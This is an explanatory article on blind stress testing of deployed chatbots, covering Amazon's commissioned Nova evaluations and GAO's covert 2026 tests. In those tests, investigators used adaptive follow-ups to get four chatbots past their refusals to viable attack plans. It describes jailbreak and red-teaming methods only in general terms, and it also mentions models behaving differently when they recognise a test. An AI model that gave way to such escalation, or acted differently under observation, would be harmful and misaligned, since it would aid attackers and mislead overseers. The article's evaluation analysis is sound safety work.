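# Blind stress testing of deployed language models

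## What a blind stress test is and who is blind to what

A blind stress test examines a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and other chatbots, as the public or paying customers get it. Outside testers act as hostile or vulnerable users would, and at least one party lacks information that could bias the result. That party may be the company that developed the model, the tester, the person who grades the answers, or the model itself.

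Suppose a pharmacy chain puts a chatbot on its website. An outside tester opens an ordinary account and writes as a customer who wants a prescription drug without a prescription. The chatbot declines. She changes her story and tries again, comes back the next day, and on the ninth attempt gets an answer that the chain's rules forbid. She removes the chatbot's name from the transcript and sends it to a pharmacist, who judges how serious the failure is. The chain first learns of the test from a letter three weeks later.

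That story illustrates most of the vocabulary. The tester was red teaming, which means testing a system by acting as an adversary would, to find its failures. She was acting out a threat scenario, which describes who would misuse the system, for what harm, and with what skill, access and time. She was trying to get past safeguards, or guardrails, which are any measures meant to prevent misuse, such as trained refusal, message filters, or rules for suspending accounts. Her ninth attempt was a jailbreak, an input or conversation that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. A jailbreak is universal if it works across most requests of a given kind. She was an adaptive tester because she changed each attempt based on the last answer instead of working through a fixed list of prompts.

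She tested the deployed system, which is the model as users reach it, with its filters, account rules and monitoring. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by Yoshua Bengio and about a hundred other researchers, similarly distinguishes a model from a system, which adds parts such as content filters and a user interface. The distinction matters because the same model can have strong filters in one product and weak ones in another.

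"Red teaming" is the loosest of these terms. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, examined six publicly reported exercises and the research literature and found no consensus on scope, structure or criteria. They quote a 2023 US executive order that describes the activity as "often in a controlled environment and in collaboration with developers", and *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) gives a working definition in nearly the same terms. A blind stress test instead takes place on a live product or something close to it, with limited or no collaboration from the developer. The phrase appears in Amazon's *Independent evaluations demonstrate Nova Premier’s safety*, where an outside testing firm uses it for its work on an Amazon model.

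### From blindfolds to unannounced break-ins

Blind testing is conventionally traced to France in 1784, when a royal commission that included Benjamin Franklin investigated "animal magnetism", or mesmerism, a fashionable healing technique. The commissioners' report, *Animal Magnetism*, records that they first tried the treatment repeatedly on themselves, felt nothing they could attribute to it, and then tested other people at Franklin's house. The *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide for medical researchers on reporting randomised trials, credits Franklin with blindfolding participants so that they did not know when he was applying the treatment. If patients feel the effects whenever they believe they are being treated, whether or not they are, the technique is not causing them.

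Medicine later extended blinding from patients to doctors, data collectors, outcome assessors and analysts, but the term "double blind" does not specify which of these groups were blinded. CONSORT cites a survey of 200 trials published as "double blind". The trials' researchers reported 18 different combinations of blinded groups, and about one trial in five had not blinded participants, healthcare providers or data collectors. CONSORT therefore tells authors to state who was blinded instead of using the term alone. The advice also applies to AI testing, where "blind" has at least as many possible meanings.

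A covert test of a language model is a blind test that the developer is not told about. The idea comes from computer security, where the defenders in an unannounced test do not know that a test is happening. In medicine, by contrast, the patient usually knows about the trial but not which treatment he is getting. NIST, the US standards agency, describes covert testing in its 2008 guide to security assessment as testing without the knowledge of an organisation's IT staff but with the full knowledge and permission of upper management. Tests of chatbots can be more secret still, because an outsider with an ordinary account does not have to ask anyone at the company. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, tested four chatbots covertly.

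### Six kinds of blindness

The pharmacy chain did not know that a test was under way, so preparation could not bias the results. A company that expects testers can tighten its filters for the week or assign extra staff to watch the logs. NIST likewise says that covert security tests give a better indication of everyday security because administrators are not on heightened alert. Covert tests find fewer weaknesses, however. According to NIST, covert testers normally exploit the most rudimentary weaknesses and fail to identify many others, and staying out of sight makes the work slow and expensive. Covert testers of a chatbot also have nobody to ask whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and Lucassen, 2025) argues that AI red teams should adopt the formal rules of engagement that cybersecurity teams work under, but the two sides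 cannot agree on rules or limits when one does not know about the test.

A developer may instead know everything about the test except the prompts. Keeping them secret guards against a developer that trains or patches its model on the test questions, whether on purpose or by accident. Accidental training is a real possibility, and *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in roughly half of 31 models. Prompts are also hard to keep secret, because a tester who queries a proprietary model through the developer's API sends every prompt to the developer in plain text. Contracts and promises not to keep logs help only as far as the tester trusts the developer to honor them.

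Trask and colleagues propose a technical solution that runs the test inside a secure enclave, which is hardware that encrypts everything in its working memory so that even the machine's owner cannot read it. The developer and the tester each check a signed fingerprint of the software inside the enclave. The developer then uploads the model and the code that runs it, and the tester uploads the prompts and the scoring code. Nothing runs until both sides have approved it. The enclave then releases the results and shuts down, without either side having seen the other's secret. In the pilot, the non-profit AVERI ran Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on prompts that no model had ever processed, drawn from the reserve of the AILuminate safety benchmark.

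The pilot shows that the arrangement can work, but it required more trust in Google than the name "double-blind" suggests. The privacy guarantee holds as long as the cloud provider and the chip maker do not collude, and Google was both the cloud provider and the model's owner. Google's services also verified the enclave's fingerprint, and AVERI accepted that some of Google's code could not be inspected. Even when the secrecy is perfect, a developer that never sees the prompts gets a score but cannot trace and repair the specific failures behind it. The enclave also held only a model and its supporting code, without the account rules and monitoring of a public product.

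Testers can be blind as well. If they do not know what safeguards the system has, they start where an ordinary attacker would, uninfluenced by the developer's view of where the weak points are. However, they spend much of their time finding out what they are up against. Herzog (2008), writing on a mailing list about the OSSTMM, a widely used security-testing manual, held that the most thorough test pairs an informed tester with a target that knows nothing of the test, and that the worst pairs an uninformed tester with a forewarned target, because it measures only the tester's skill and the target's ability to avoid harm. The manual calls this worst case "blind", according to the textbook *Hands-On Web Penetration Testing with Metasploit*. A company that commissions a test and tells the testers nothing about its defences gets this kind of test, unless it also hides the timing or the prompts.

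A stress test can also hide from testers which model is answering. Testers who know may give up early on one model and persist with another, because they have favourites and have heard which models are said to be easy to break. Hiding the model's identity evens out their effort and makes comparisons between models fairer. But it also makes the test less realistic, because real attackers know which chatbot they are using and can look up what has worked on it before. CONSORT describes the same trade-off in pragmatic trials, which are designed to resemble ordinary care. Blinding makes these trials less realistic because patients in ordinary care are not blinded.

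Graders are the easiest party to blind, and there is a good argument for always doing it. According to CONSORT, blinding matters most when the outcome is partly a matter of judgement, such as pain, and is unlikely to matter for an outcome like death. Lack of blinding has usually been associated with exaggerated treatment effects, though some investigations found no such bias. Deciding whether a chatbot's answer is harmful often takes judgement, and a grader who knows that the answer came from a company with a good safety record may read a borderline case generously. *Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (2026) calls the gap between scores given with and without the model's name "Identity-Aware Bias", and tries to measure it by having language models score one another's answers under both conditions.

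Removing the model's name may not be enough to blind a grader. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), the researchers also removed identifying metadata from the responses before human participants rated them, 620 ratings each. *A Consensus-Based Framework for Relative Preference Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) goes further and removes formatting and stylistic markers that could identify a model, "where possible". That qualification is a weakness because models have recognisable styles. Drug trials have had the same problem with placebos that differ slightly in taste or colour. Blind graders also lose context, because the text alone does not show whether the product displayed a crisis helpline beside the answer or suspended the account a minute later.

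The last party is the model. Some models recognise tests, and a model's outputs may differ when a prompt looks like one, so a result can describe little more than behaviour under test. Similarly, a patient in a medical trial may respond differently because he knows which treatment he is getting. To remove this bias, the tester has to make the test look like ordinary use, with plausible accounts and natural conversations. That means giving up much of what makes testing cheap and repeatable, such as sending thousands of uniform prompts in a batch. Unlike the other parties, the model cannot be blinded simply by withholding information, because the clues are in the prompts themselves.

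A test can combine these kinds of blindness, but one kind cannot replace another. On Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, the graders are blind because visitors vote between two answers without knowing which models wrote them. Trask and colleagues cite a finding that one leading lab tested 27 private variants of a model there and published the top scorer. Blinding the voters did not prevent this selection, because the lab could see all the scores.

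### Two meanings of "black-box"

The term "black-box" causes more confusion than "blind" because some people use it for what the tester cannot see and others for what the developer cannot see. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) follows the usage of software testing. A tester with black-box access can only design inputs, submit them and analyse the outputs. White-box access opens up the model's internal workings, and grey-box access opens up part of them. The paper adds "outside-the-box" access, which covers documents, training data, deployment details and the developer's own test results. Amazon's account of its Nova Premier tests, by contrast, explains black-box evaluations as ones "where model developers don’t have access to the test prompts". The Metasploit textbook gives "black box" as another name for a test in which the tester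 knows nothing about the target and the target has had no notice.

Ordinary testing through a developer's interface is black-box in one sense but not the other, because the tester cannot see the model's internals but the developer can see the prompts. It seems best to keep "black-box" for its established meaning, that the tester sees only inputs and outputs, and to state explicitly when the prompts are hidden from the developer.

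In that established sense, nearly every outside test of a deployed system is black-box, and researchers disagree about how much this matters. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum an auditor needs, and that its results reflect how the system would behave in practice. Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough. Black-box testers cannot study a filter separately from the model behind it, and they can try only a tiny part of the possible inputs. A developer that knows the tests can also correct the outputs on those cases without fixing the underlying flaw. Both positions are partly right, since black-box testing gives direct evidence of what a user could get out of the system on the day of the test, but only weak evidence of why, or of what other prompts would have produced.

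### Benchmarks, capability tests and uplift studies

A benchmark is a fixed set of prompts with a scoring rule, so anyone can run it again on another model. Stress testing gives up some of that repeatability in order to search for failures. NVIDIA's *Defining LLM Red Teaming*, which draws on interviews with dozens of practitioners, distinguishes the two by what their results can prove. A single failure shows that the failure is possible. Low marks on a public benchmark reveal weaknesses, but full marks do not show that a model is secure, because its developer may have patched it against those prompts. Keeping the prompts secret, as in the AILuminate pilot, prevents such patching, but the prompts still do not adapt to the model's answers.

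Feffer and colleagues describe testers with limited time who kept returning to the same risk area because harmful outputs were easy to get there, while harder areas could go untested. Testers who are skilled enough are also almost certain to find some failure. GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025) states that no current generative AI system is immune to misuse. How much work a failure took is therefore more informative than the fact that it occurred. NVIDIA's practitioners worry more about a harm that surfaces after one short sentence than about one that needs long, elaborate manipulation.

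Developers sometimes give experts a version of the model without its safeguards, to learn what it could do at worst. Such a capability test and a stress test can give opposite results, because a model may have dangerous knowledge but safeguards that hold, or weak safeguards but little dangerous knowledge.

Neither of them measures whether the output would help anyone. An uplift study does. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it as a comparison between how people perform a task with access to an AI system and how they perform with a baseline, such as the internet without AI. The baseline group is like a control group in medicine. If people with the model do no better than people with a search engine, the uplift is zero, even if the transcripts look alarming. A stress tester who extracts a forbidden answer has shown that a safeguard failed, but not how much a real attacker would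 have gained from the answer.

### Four questions for any blind stress test

Companies and regulators usually want a stress test to give them deployment confidence, a justified belief that harm from a system in real use will stay below a stated level. How much confidence a test can justify depends on who was blind, where the threat came from, who judged the answers, and what changed afterwards. Feffer and colleagues propose a much longer list of questions for planning a red-teaming exercise, most of which fall under the last three of these factors. The list includes a question about what access the testers have, but no separate question about what the developer knows.

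Saying who is blind to what means naming a party and the information that party lacks. Calling a test "independent" is not enough, because an independent firm can be fully briefed, and its client can know the date, the topics and the prompts.

Whoever writes the scenarios decides what the test can find. These threat scenarios may come from the developer's list of forbidden topics, the tester's experience, or harm that has already happened. A developer that has never seen the prompts can still shape the result by choosing the categories. The tester's time and skill also matter. NIST points out that security testers work under limits, especially of time, while malicious attackers can take as long as they need.

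Judges reduce the transcripts to a number, such as an attack success rate or a flag rate. An attack success rate is the share of attempts that produce a prohibited result under a stated grading rule. A flag rate is the share of a model's responses that graders mark as violating a policy. Changing the rule or the policy can change these rates even if the model stays the same, so they are less comparable across tests than they look. A system that refuses everything would score well on both, so a careful judge also counts false refusals, which are refusals of legitimate requests.

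The hardest thing to find out about a test is often whether anything changed afterwards. Feffer and colleagues found no standard for disclosure, and the public could see specific examples of the harmful behaviour in only half of their six cases. Flaws are also harder to repair than in ordinary software. Sinha and colleagues argue that AI systems often contain bugs that nobody can patch, so a developer has to put filters or monitoring around them instead. A developer that blocks the exact prompts from a report may have fixed very little, and testers need to return with new prompts to find out.

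## Amazon's commissioned tests of Nova Premier

In May 2025 Amazon published the results of two outside evaluations of Nova Premier, then its most capable language model. Businesses could use the model through Bedrock, Amazon's cloud service for AI models. ActiveFence, a safety and security firm now called Alice, tested Premier with hostile prompts that its experts had written by hand. Another firm, PRISM Eval, used software that made repeated attempts until the model produced something harmful.

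In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *Amazon winds down most of its Nova AI models* that Amazon still supports Premier for existing customers but no longer treats it as a development priority. The tests remain a useful case because Amazon published both the numbers and the conclusion it drew from them, so an outsider can check whether the conclusion follows from the numbers.

### Flag rates and steps to elicit

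ActiveFence's prompts covered the eight categories of Amazon's responsible-AI policy, which include safety, fairness and bias, and privacy and security. ActiveFence also gave the same prompts to two rival models, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning mode off and OpenAI's GPT-4.1. About 12.0% of Premier's responses were flagged, compared with 20.6% of Claude's and 22.4% of GPT-4.1's. Amazon concluded that Premier was the safest of the three.

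PRISM Eval instead measured how many attempts it takes to get harmful content out of a model. Its software, the Behavior Elicitation Tool, tries to elicit a particular kind of content, such as defamation or help with a violent crime, and makes a more sophisticated attempt each time the model declines. The number of attempts is called "steps to elicit", and a higher number is better. Amazon reported averages for six models or model settings, using the most aggressive version of the test.

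| Model | Flag rate (ActiveFence) | Average steps to elicit (PRISM Eval) |
|---|---|---|
| Nova Premier | 12.0% | 43 |
| Nova Pro | not reported | 52 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | not reported | 37.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 20.6% | 9.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning on | not reported | 11.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | not reported | 6.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 22.4% | not reported |

Just below the post's title, Amazon wrote that Premier "comes out on top" in both exercises, but on PRISM Eval's measure it came second to Nova Pro, an older and less capable Amazon model. The body of the post is more carefully worded and credits the Nova models jointly. Pro led Premier by nine steps, while Premier led Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 by only about five. If the five-step gap is evidence that Premier was safer than that Claude model, the nine-step gap is evidence that it was less safe than Pro.

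The newer Claude also did much worse than the older one on this measure. ActiveFence's comparison included only the newer Claude and left out Nova Pro. That may have been natural, since Amazon was launching Premier against current rivals. But the claim that Premier had the lowest flag rate covers only three models and excludes the strongest competitors on the other test.

An average number of steps can obscure easy targets. If one harmful request takes 85 attempts and another takes one, the average is 43, but an attacker who is happy with either will choose the easy one. Amazon reduced this problem by publishing a chart of the steps for each category of harm, and it singled out hate speech and defamation as strong areas for Nova. It did not explain how the average treats requests on which the tool never succeeds. The metric was also designed for models without a reasoning mode, so the figure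 for Claude with reasoning turned on is harder to interpret.

A program that made an attempt every ten seconds would complete 43 attempts in about seven minutes. A casual user typing by hand could well make 10 attempts but give up before reaching 43.

For the ActiveFence test, Amazon did not report the number of prompts, the rule for flagging a response, how often the graders agreed, the uncertainty of the flag rates or the severity of the flagged responses. A month earlier, in its technical report on Premier, Amazon (2025) gave 95% confidence intervals for many of the capability benchmark scores, along with the formula for them. Premier scored 57.1% ± 6.9 points on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Outside readers cannot calculate such a margin for the flag rates without the number of prompts.

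### Who was blind, and to what

Amazon commissioned both evaluations, so neither was covert. For PRISM Eval's test, Amazon specified what it did not know, namely the prompts.

The ActiveFence test is harder to classify, although it is the one ActiveFence's Guy Paltieli called a "blind stress test". He does not explain in Amazon's post who was blind. The firm, since renamed Alice, has published two versions of a case study about the work, ActiveFence's *Validate Model Safety and Benchmark Against Competitors for Responsible Deployment* and Alice's longer page of the same title (2026). Both advertise the firm's services. Alice explains in the longer version that the evaluations were blind so that "internal assumptions or model familiarity" would not influence them.

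This suggests that the testers were the blind party, working without Amazon's view of where the model was weak. If so, and if Amazon knew the prompts and the timing, the test paired an uninformed tester with a forewarned target, the combination Herzog ranked lowest. Alice does not specify whether Amazon saw the prompts in advance, or whether the graders knew which of the three models had written an answer. Hiding the models' names from the graders would have been easy, and it would have been the most valuable form of blinding for a comparison between a client's model and its competitors.

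The remark about familiarity is also hard to reconcile with the firm's history with Nova, although the people who ran the blind test may have been new to the models. In *How Alice Helps Amazon Build Safer Models*, an article on the firm's website, Berger (2025) describes the firm's red teaming of the first Nova models and adds that it gave Amazon the data needed to mitigate the weaknesses it found. Amazon's technical report names ActiveFence among the firms it used for red teaming Premier, and says that feedback from outside partners went into the model's development.

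That history could have biased the comparison in Premier's favour. If Amazon trained Premier on data from ActiveFence, the model was better prepared for the firm's style of attack than its two rivals, unless Anthropic and OpenAI had bought similar help. The comparison could also have been biased against Premier. Alice says its experts aimed their prompts at Premier's most critical risk areas, and prompts tailored to one model usually work less well on others, which would have made Premier look worse than it was. Amazon has published too little for an outsider to estimate either effect.

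### Before or after the decisions

Amazon wrote that it sought the outside evaluations once the final model was ready. Alice claims that its findings "directly informed Amazon's pre-launch safety decisions". The two statements are compatible, because a company that has finished training a model still has to decide whether to release it, to whom, and with which filters. However, Alice does not name any decision that changed, and Amazon's post does not mention any fixes in response to the flagged answers. The shorter, earlier version of the case study does not include the claim about Amazon's decisions.

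A sentence about confidence has changed in a similar way. In Amazon's post, Paltieli of ActiveFence says that the firm "helped evaluate" Premier's security posture so that Amazon could deploy the model with greater confidence. Nearly the same sentence appears without a speaker in ActiveFence's case study, but there the firm "strengthened" the security posture, which is a claim of improvement rather than evaluation. Alice's version attributes the sentence to Rahul Gupta, a senior manager at Amazon, which turns the supplier's description of its own work into a customer's endorsement.

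Some of this may come from confusing two jobs. ActiveFence's red teaming during development could well have strengthened Premier, since Amazon was still changing the model. A test of the finished model could only have affected the filters around it, the terms of release, or the next model. When a tester advertises both jobs on one page, a reader can easily credit the published 12.0%, which comes from the test of the finished model, to the finding and fixing done during development.

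### From a lower flag rate to "greater confidence"

Amazon's post moves from the flag rates to confidence in the model's guardrails. Spelled out, the inference needs something like these premises:

1. The prompts resemble what hostile users will send.
2. The graders treated all three models' answers alike.
3. The difference in flag rates comes from the models, and not from chance or the set-up.
4. A lower flag rate means less harm.
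5. A model that does less harm than two rivals is safe enough to deploy.

Readers mostly have to trust ActiveFence that the prompts were realistic. Paltieli mentions "realistic threat scenarios", but neither Amazon nor ActiveFence has published one. The categories came from Amazon's policy, so the results would miss any kind of harm that the policy overlooks. All three models apparently received the same fixed set of prompts, which makes the comparison fairer, but a real attacker would read the refusal and try something else. PRISM Eval's software did escalate, and it found a wider gap between the two models that appear in both tests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's flag rate in ActiveFence's test was 1.7 times Premier's, while in PRISM Eval's test Premier took more than four times as many steps to break as Sonnet. The size of Premier's advantage therefore depends heavily on the method, but both tests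 favored Premier, and this agreement is the best evidence in Amazon's post.

Amazon calls the result a third-party flag rate, which presumably means that ActiveFence did the grading. That is better than Amazon grading its own model, but a published grading rule would have helped, because a firm that had worked for Amazon had to decide many borderline cases involving both Amazon's model and its competitors'.

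The set-up may also have differed between models. ActiveFence accessed Premier through Bedrock and GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's API. In its account of how it made the first Nova models, Amazon describes one filter for user inputs and another for model outputs. If Premier had such filters switched on and a rival did not, the test compared a filtered model with an unfiltered one. That could be the right comparison for a customer choosing between the products as sold, but it would not show that Premier itself was the better-behaved model.

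A flag rate counts every violation equally, however serious it is. If each model gave a thousand answers, and Premier's 120 violations were all serious while Claude's 206 were all mild, Premier would have the lower rate but could still do more harm. There is no reason to think this happened, but the published results don't rule it out. Over-refusal could also explain a low rate, and Amazon did not publish a rate of false refusals with the flag rates.

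The weakest step is the one from "safer than two rivals" to "safe enough". Confidence in deploying a model requires a stated level of harm, and Amazon stated none for this test. If one hostile prompt in eight gets a prohibited answer, the resulting harm depends on how many hostile users there are, how often they try and what they can do with the answers. A comparison with competitors doesn't measure any of these, so it can't show whether any of the three models was safe enough to release.

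The phrase "greater confidence" is justified if it means only more confidence than before. ActiveFence's tests could have shown that Premier was far worse than its rivals, and they showed the opposite, which should raise anyone's confidence a little. Amazon also had other grounds for releasing the model. According to its technical report, it separately evaluated whether Premier could help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or automated AI research, and concluded that the model stayed below the company's critical thresholds. The flag rates were a poor basis for deciding whether to release a model, though they could help a customer choose between the three.

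Amazon called the assessments "a point-in-time snapshot", conceded that no AI system can guarantee perfect safety in all scenarios, and said that it keeps monitoring its models after deployment. This caveat covers changes in the model and in the attacks on it, but not the missing grading rule or the unknown severity, which would be problems even on the day of the test.

### Testing Nova 2 during training

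Amazon brought in an outside tester, Chatterbox Labs, much earlier for its next generation of models, Nova 2. Chatterbox, which Red Hat has since bought, makes software that automatically attacks language models and scores the results. *Integrating Safety Testing into GenAI Development*, by Dupuy, Battersby and colleagues, describes how the two companies used it on successive checkpoints, or saved versions of a model still in training. All the contributors work for Amazon or Chatterbox, so this is also an insider account, but it is more open about what went wrong than the 2025 post.

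Chatterbox installed its software inside Amazon's network. Dupuy, Battersby and colleagues explain in *Testing GenAI models alongside model builds*, a draft report on the same project, that sending an unfinished model to an outside company is often tedious or impossible. A testing team with members from both companies ran the software on each new version and met every two weeks to discuss the results. The testing team then passed general findings, such as the overall score and descriptions of the jailbreak techniques, to a separate training team. The training team tried to fix the weaknesses, and the cycle started again with the next version.

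The companies withheld the test prompts from everyone at Amazon, including the trainers and the Amazon employees on the testing team. They did this to prevent overfitting, in which a model learns a test's particular questions instead of the general lesson. Trainers who are told only that the model is weak against a certain technique have to improve its resistance to that technique in general.

Earlier, while developing the first Nova models, Amazon kept adding examples from past red-teaming exercises to its internal benchmarks, which it said prevented overfitting. New examples keep a benchmark current and help to catch old weaknesses that return. But the company that trains the model still controls the questions, whereas an outsider controlled them in the Chatterbox tests.

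The separation was not perfect. Trainers received descriptions of the techniques, so they could prepare the model for Chatterbox's attacks and neglect others. The prompts also ran on Amazon's network, so their secrecy depended on how well the two companies kept to the arrangement. Dupuy and colleagues offer some evidence that the improvement was general, since the models also improved on separate internal test sets, but the researchers add that the Chatterbox findings cannot account for all of that gain.

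Safety did not improve steadily from version to version. In one comparison, later checkpoints scored higher on SWE-Bench, a test of fixing real software bugs, but an intermediate checkpoint had a slightly lower attack success rate than the one that followed. Adding safety data did not reliably strengthen the defences. One reason was that the trainers were also adding borderline examples to stop the model from refusing legitimate requests. Another was that training a model to follow users' instructions can weaken its resistance to jailbreaks.

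The two latest versions had similar average attack success rates but were vulnerable to different techniques. A developer looking only at the average would miss that a particular technique might work much better or much worse on the new version. Combining techniques could also raise the success rate above what single techniques achieved, so testing each attack separately can understate a model's vulnerability.

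As the models developed, they began to give kinds of answers that the judge, which decides whether a response is a violation, did not handle well. The team updated the judge to keep its accuracy above 95%. This was sensible, but a fair comparison between checkpoints then requires regrading the old answers with the updated judge.

The draft and Red Hat's later account of the project differ on how much the tests prove. The software modifies a prompt step by step until the model gives a harmful response or the software runs out of modifications. In the draft, Dupuy and colleagues write that this "guaranteed" that better scores meant real-world robustness, but a finite list of modifications cannot guarantee that. Red Hat now owns the product and has reason to promote it, yet it claims only stronger evidence. It notes that the tests covered only jailbreak attempts and refusals, which are one part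 of Amazon's safety work. It also reports that early versions of the model needed additional safeguards in several risk areas, and that the findings led to better refusals and safer behaviour in long conversations. It does not disclose the specific attacks, for security reasons.

This arrangement was less realistic than the evaluations of Premier because the model tested was an unfinished checkpoint inside Amazon's network, not the deployed system. But Amazon could still retrain the model when a test went badly, then use the withheld prompts to check whether the retraining had worked.

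### How Amazon tests its newer models

Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework, which sets the critical thresholds, commits the company to several methods, including automated benchmarks and red teaming by both its own experts and outside vendors. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) describes how Amazon applied the framework to one of the Nova 2 models. Outside organisations reviewed test results, scoring rubrics and notes on the safety grading. Nemesys Insights did this for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and METR, which evaluates what AI systems can do on their own, did it for automated AI research.

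Nemesys also ran an uplift study with nearly 800 participants and concluded that the model stayed below the threshold for weapons of mass destruction overall, but gave meaningful help with the scientific and technical side of planning a radiological attack. Amazon responded by extending its filters and monitoring for those topics. Krishna and colleagues, all Amazon employees, give no figure for how much of the uplift remained afterward. Still, they report an unwelcome finding and the company's response to it, while Amazon reported neither for Premier's flagged answers.

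The thresholds also avoid the weakest step in the argument about Premier, which is the comparison with rivals. A model crosses the weapons threshold if it gives interactive, expert-level instruction, beyond what public sources offer, that would let a non-expert reliably produce and deploy such a weapon. Deciding whether a model does this takes judgement, but it doesn't depend on whether the model is better than GPT-4.1. The threshold is also far too high to be a standard for the everyday harms in ActiveFence's eight categories, such as biased answers or leaks of private information.

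Amazon released its newest model, Ergo, on 1 December 2026. Amazon's announcement (2026) compares Ergo with a dozen other models on coding, science and office work. Some of the tasks come from Amazon's own businesses, and the company kept their data out of training, much as it had kept Chatterbox's prompts from the Nova trainers. According to Krishna and colleagues, the framework requires a risk assessment before every release, so Ergo should have had one.

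Amazon has released Ergo's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, but not Premier's. Anyone with enough hardware can run a copy of Ergo without an Amazon account and without any filters or monitoring that Amazon provides on its own service. Outsiders can test their copy for as long as they like without Amazon seeing their prompts. If they find a serious weakness, Amazon can publish a corrected version, but it cannot fix copies people have already downloaded.

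## The US Government Accountability Office's covert tests of four chatbots

In spring 2026, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) posed as ordinary users and tried to get ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to help them plan attacks. None of the four companies behind these chatbots knew that a test was under way, whereas Amazon had commissioned the tests of Nova Premier. All four chatbots refused at first, but each took less than 12 hours to give the investigators information that GAO judged viable for an attack. GAO published the results in *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026), report number GAO-27-108814, dated 16 October and released on 18 November.

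### From a senator's request to four tests

Maggie Hassan, a Democratic senator from New Hampshire, asked GAO for the study. According to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026), she wanted the agency to describe how people could misuse commercial AI tools in ways that worsen threats to national security and harm the economy. GAO usually reviews the work of government, and Kevin Walsh, who directs its IT and cybersecurity audits, said this project was something of a departure.

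GAO designed its tests to answer Hassan's question of how misuse could happen, and examples are enough to answer it. One successful test shows that a chatbot can help someone plan an attack, though measuring how often this happens would take many tests. Much of the criticism concerns other questions, such as which chatbot is safest or how much a chatbot adds to what a search engine already offers.

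After talking to experts, GAO chose two threat scenarios. In one, the user wants to build an explosive device and cause mass casualties. In the other, the user wants to attack the electrical grid and cause economic harm. Unlike the categories in ActiveFence's test of Nova Premier, GAO's scenarios did not come from a developer's policy. But two scenarios cover very little. Both concern physical attacks, so the results don't show how the chatbots handle fraud, hacking or a suicidal user.

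GAO selected the four most popular platforms as of April 2026, based on usage statistics. That makes sense if the concern is the chatbots almost anyone already has on their phone. But a hostile user would look for the chatbot that is easiest to misuse, which may well be a less popular one from a company with a smaller safety team.

The auditors then randomly assigned two platforms to each scenario and gave each platform a letter from A to D. Random assignment kept them from saving the more alarming scenario for a chatbot they already thought was weak. It could do little else, because four platforms can be divided evenly between two scenarios in only six ways.

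The companies did not know they were being tested, but the investigators knew which chatbot they were writing to. The letters used in place of the companies' names hide their identities only from GAO's readers. This makes it harder for an attacker to use the report to find the weakest chatbot, but it does not reduce bias in the tests.

### Undercover accounts and a 24-hour limit

Markus Brinsa, who runs a company called SEIKOURI and writes about chatbot failures, describes the investigators' methods in *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (2026). By his account, they opened individual accounts under invented identities, posing as ordinary people who knew little about AI. They began on free accounts and later bought subscriptions to Claude, Gemini and Grok, which allowed heavier use.

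The investigators started with existing prompts from NIST, academic studies and MITRE, a non-profit research organisation that works for the US government. These prompts failed on all four platforms. They then improvised, choosing each follow-up based on the chatbot's last answer, and this worked on all four.

GAO tested the four most popular chatbots with both prewritten prompts and adaptive testers, and only the adaptive testers got past the chatbots' safeguards. If GAO had used only the prewritten prompts, it could have reported that all four chatbots passed. The companies may have trained their models to refuse these published prompts.

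GAO says its investigators used "common safeguard-bypassing techniques", which it has not published. The word "common" suggests that an attacker would not need a research laboratory. The investigators posed as people who knew little about AI, but they were professionals with time to persist, so a complete beginner might not have done as well. GAO cautions that the time needed could vary with the topic and the user's experience. The 12-hour figure is how long the investigators took, and a real novice might take much longer or give up.

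GAO also set a rule that each test would end as soon as the platform produced potentially feasible information, or after 24 working hours without any. All four tests lasted less than 12 working hours.

The limit of 24 working hours made it possible for a chatbot to pass. Without it, investigators could have continued for months and reported only the eventual success. Amazon's comparison of flag rates had no threshold for passing, only a ranking against two rivals. But 24 working hours is only three eight-hour days, and a patient attacker could continue for longer. Because each test ended at the first success, the results also do not show how much more a chatbot would have given to someone who kept trying.

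### Refusals, deletions and a late suspension

The investigators' prompts triggered safeguards on every platform. The chatbots denied requests, and some companies removed content or suspended an account. Brinsa reports that one company suspended the undercover account only after the testing had ended, and two others deleted parts of the chat history the day after. GAO could not tell whether the deletions were safeguards or errors. Raw Story's *Chatbots tricked into plotting mass-casualty bombings as guardrails fail* (2026), which relays reporting by the broadcaster MS NOW, mentions only one such deletion.

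A suspension cannot take back information that the user has already read. It could still prevent an attack if someone at the company looked at the account and called the police, since an attacker needs time to carry out a plan. Covert tests could also record whether anyone at the company raises the alarm and how quickly. Investigators would have to arrange such tests with the police beforehand so that officers did not waste time on a fictional suspect.

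Some news outlets led with the safeguards triggering and others with the investigators getting past them, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *GAO's Chatbots Produced Attack Plans. The Coverage Split Over the Word "Failed"* (2026), a machine-written comparison of 11 outlets. Walsh told an interviewer that "those safeguards didn't work".

He is right if safeguards are meant to keep information from a determined user. If they are meant to make misuse slower and more tiring, they had some effect, because the prewritten prompts failed and the investigators had to work for their results. It is unclear how many real attackers a few hours of refusals would discourage, but they would probably not deter someone prepared to spend weeks on an attack.

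### What GAO meant by "viable"

Each chatbot suggested a method and a place, and three of the four also suggested a time. GAO then had to decide whether any of the suggestions would work, because a chatbot can produce a plan that sounds convincing but makes no sense.

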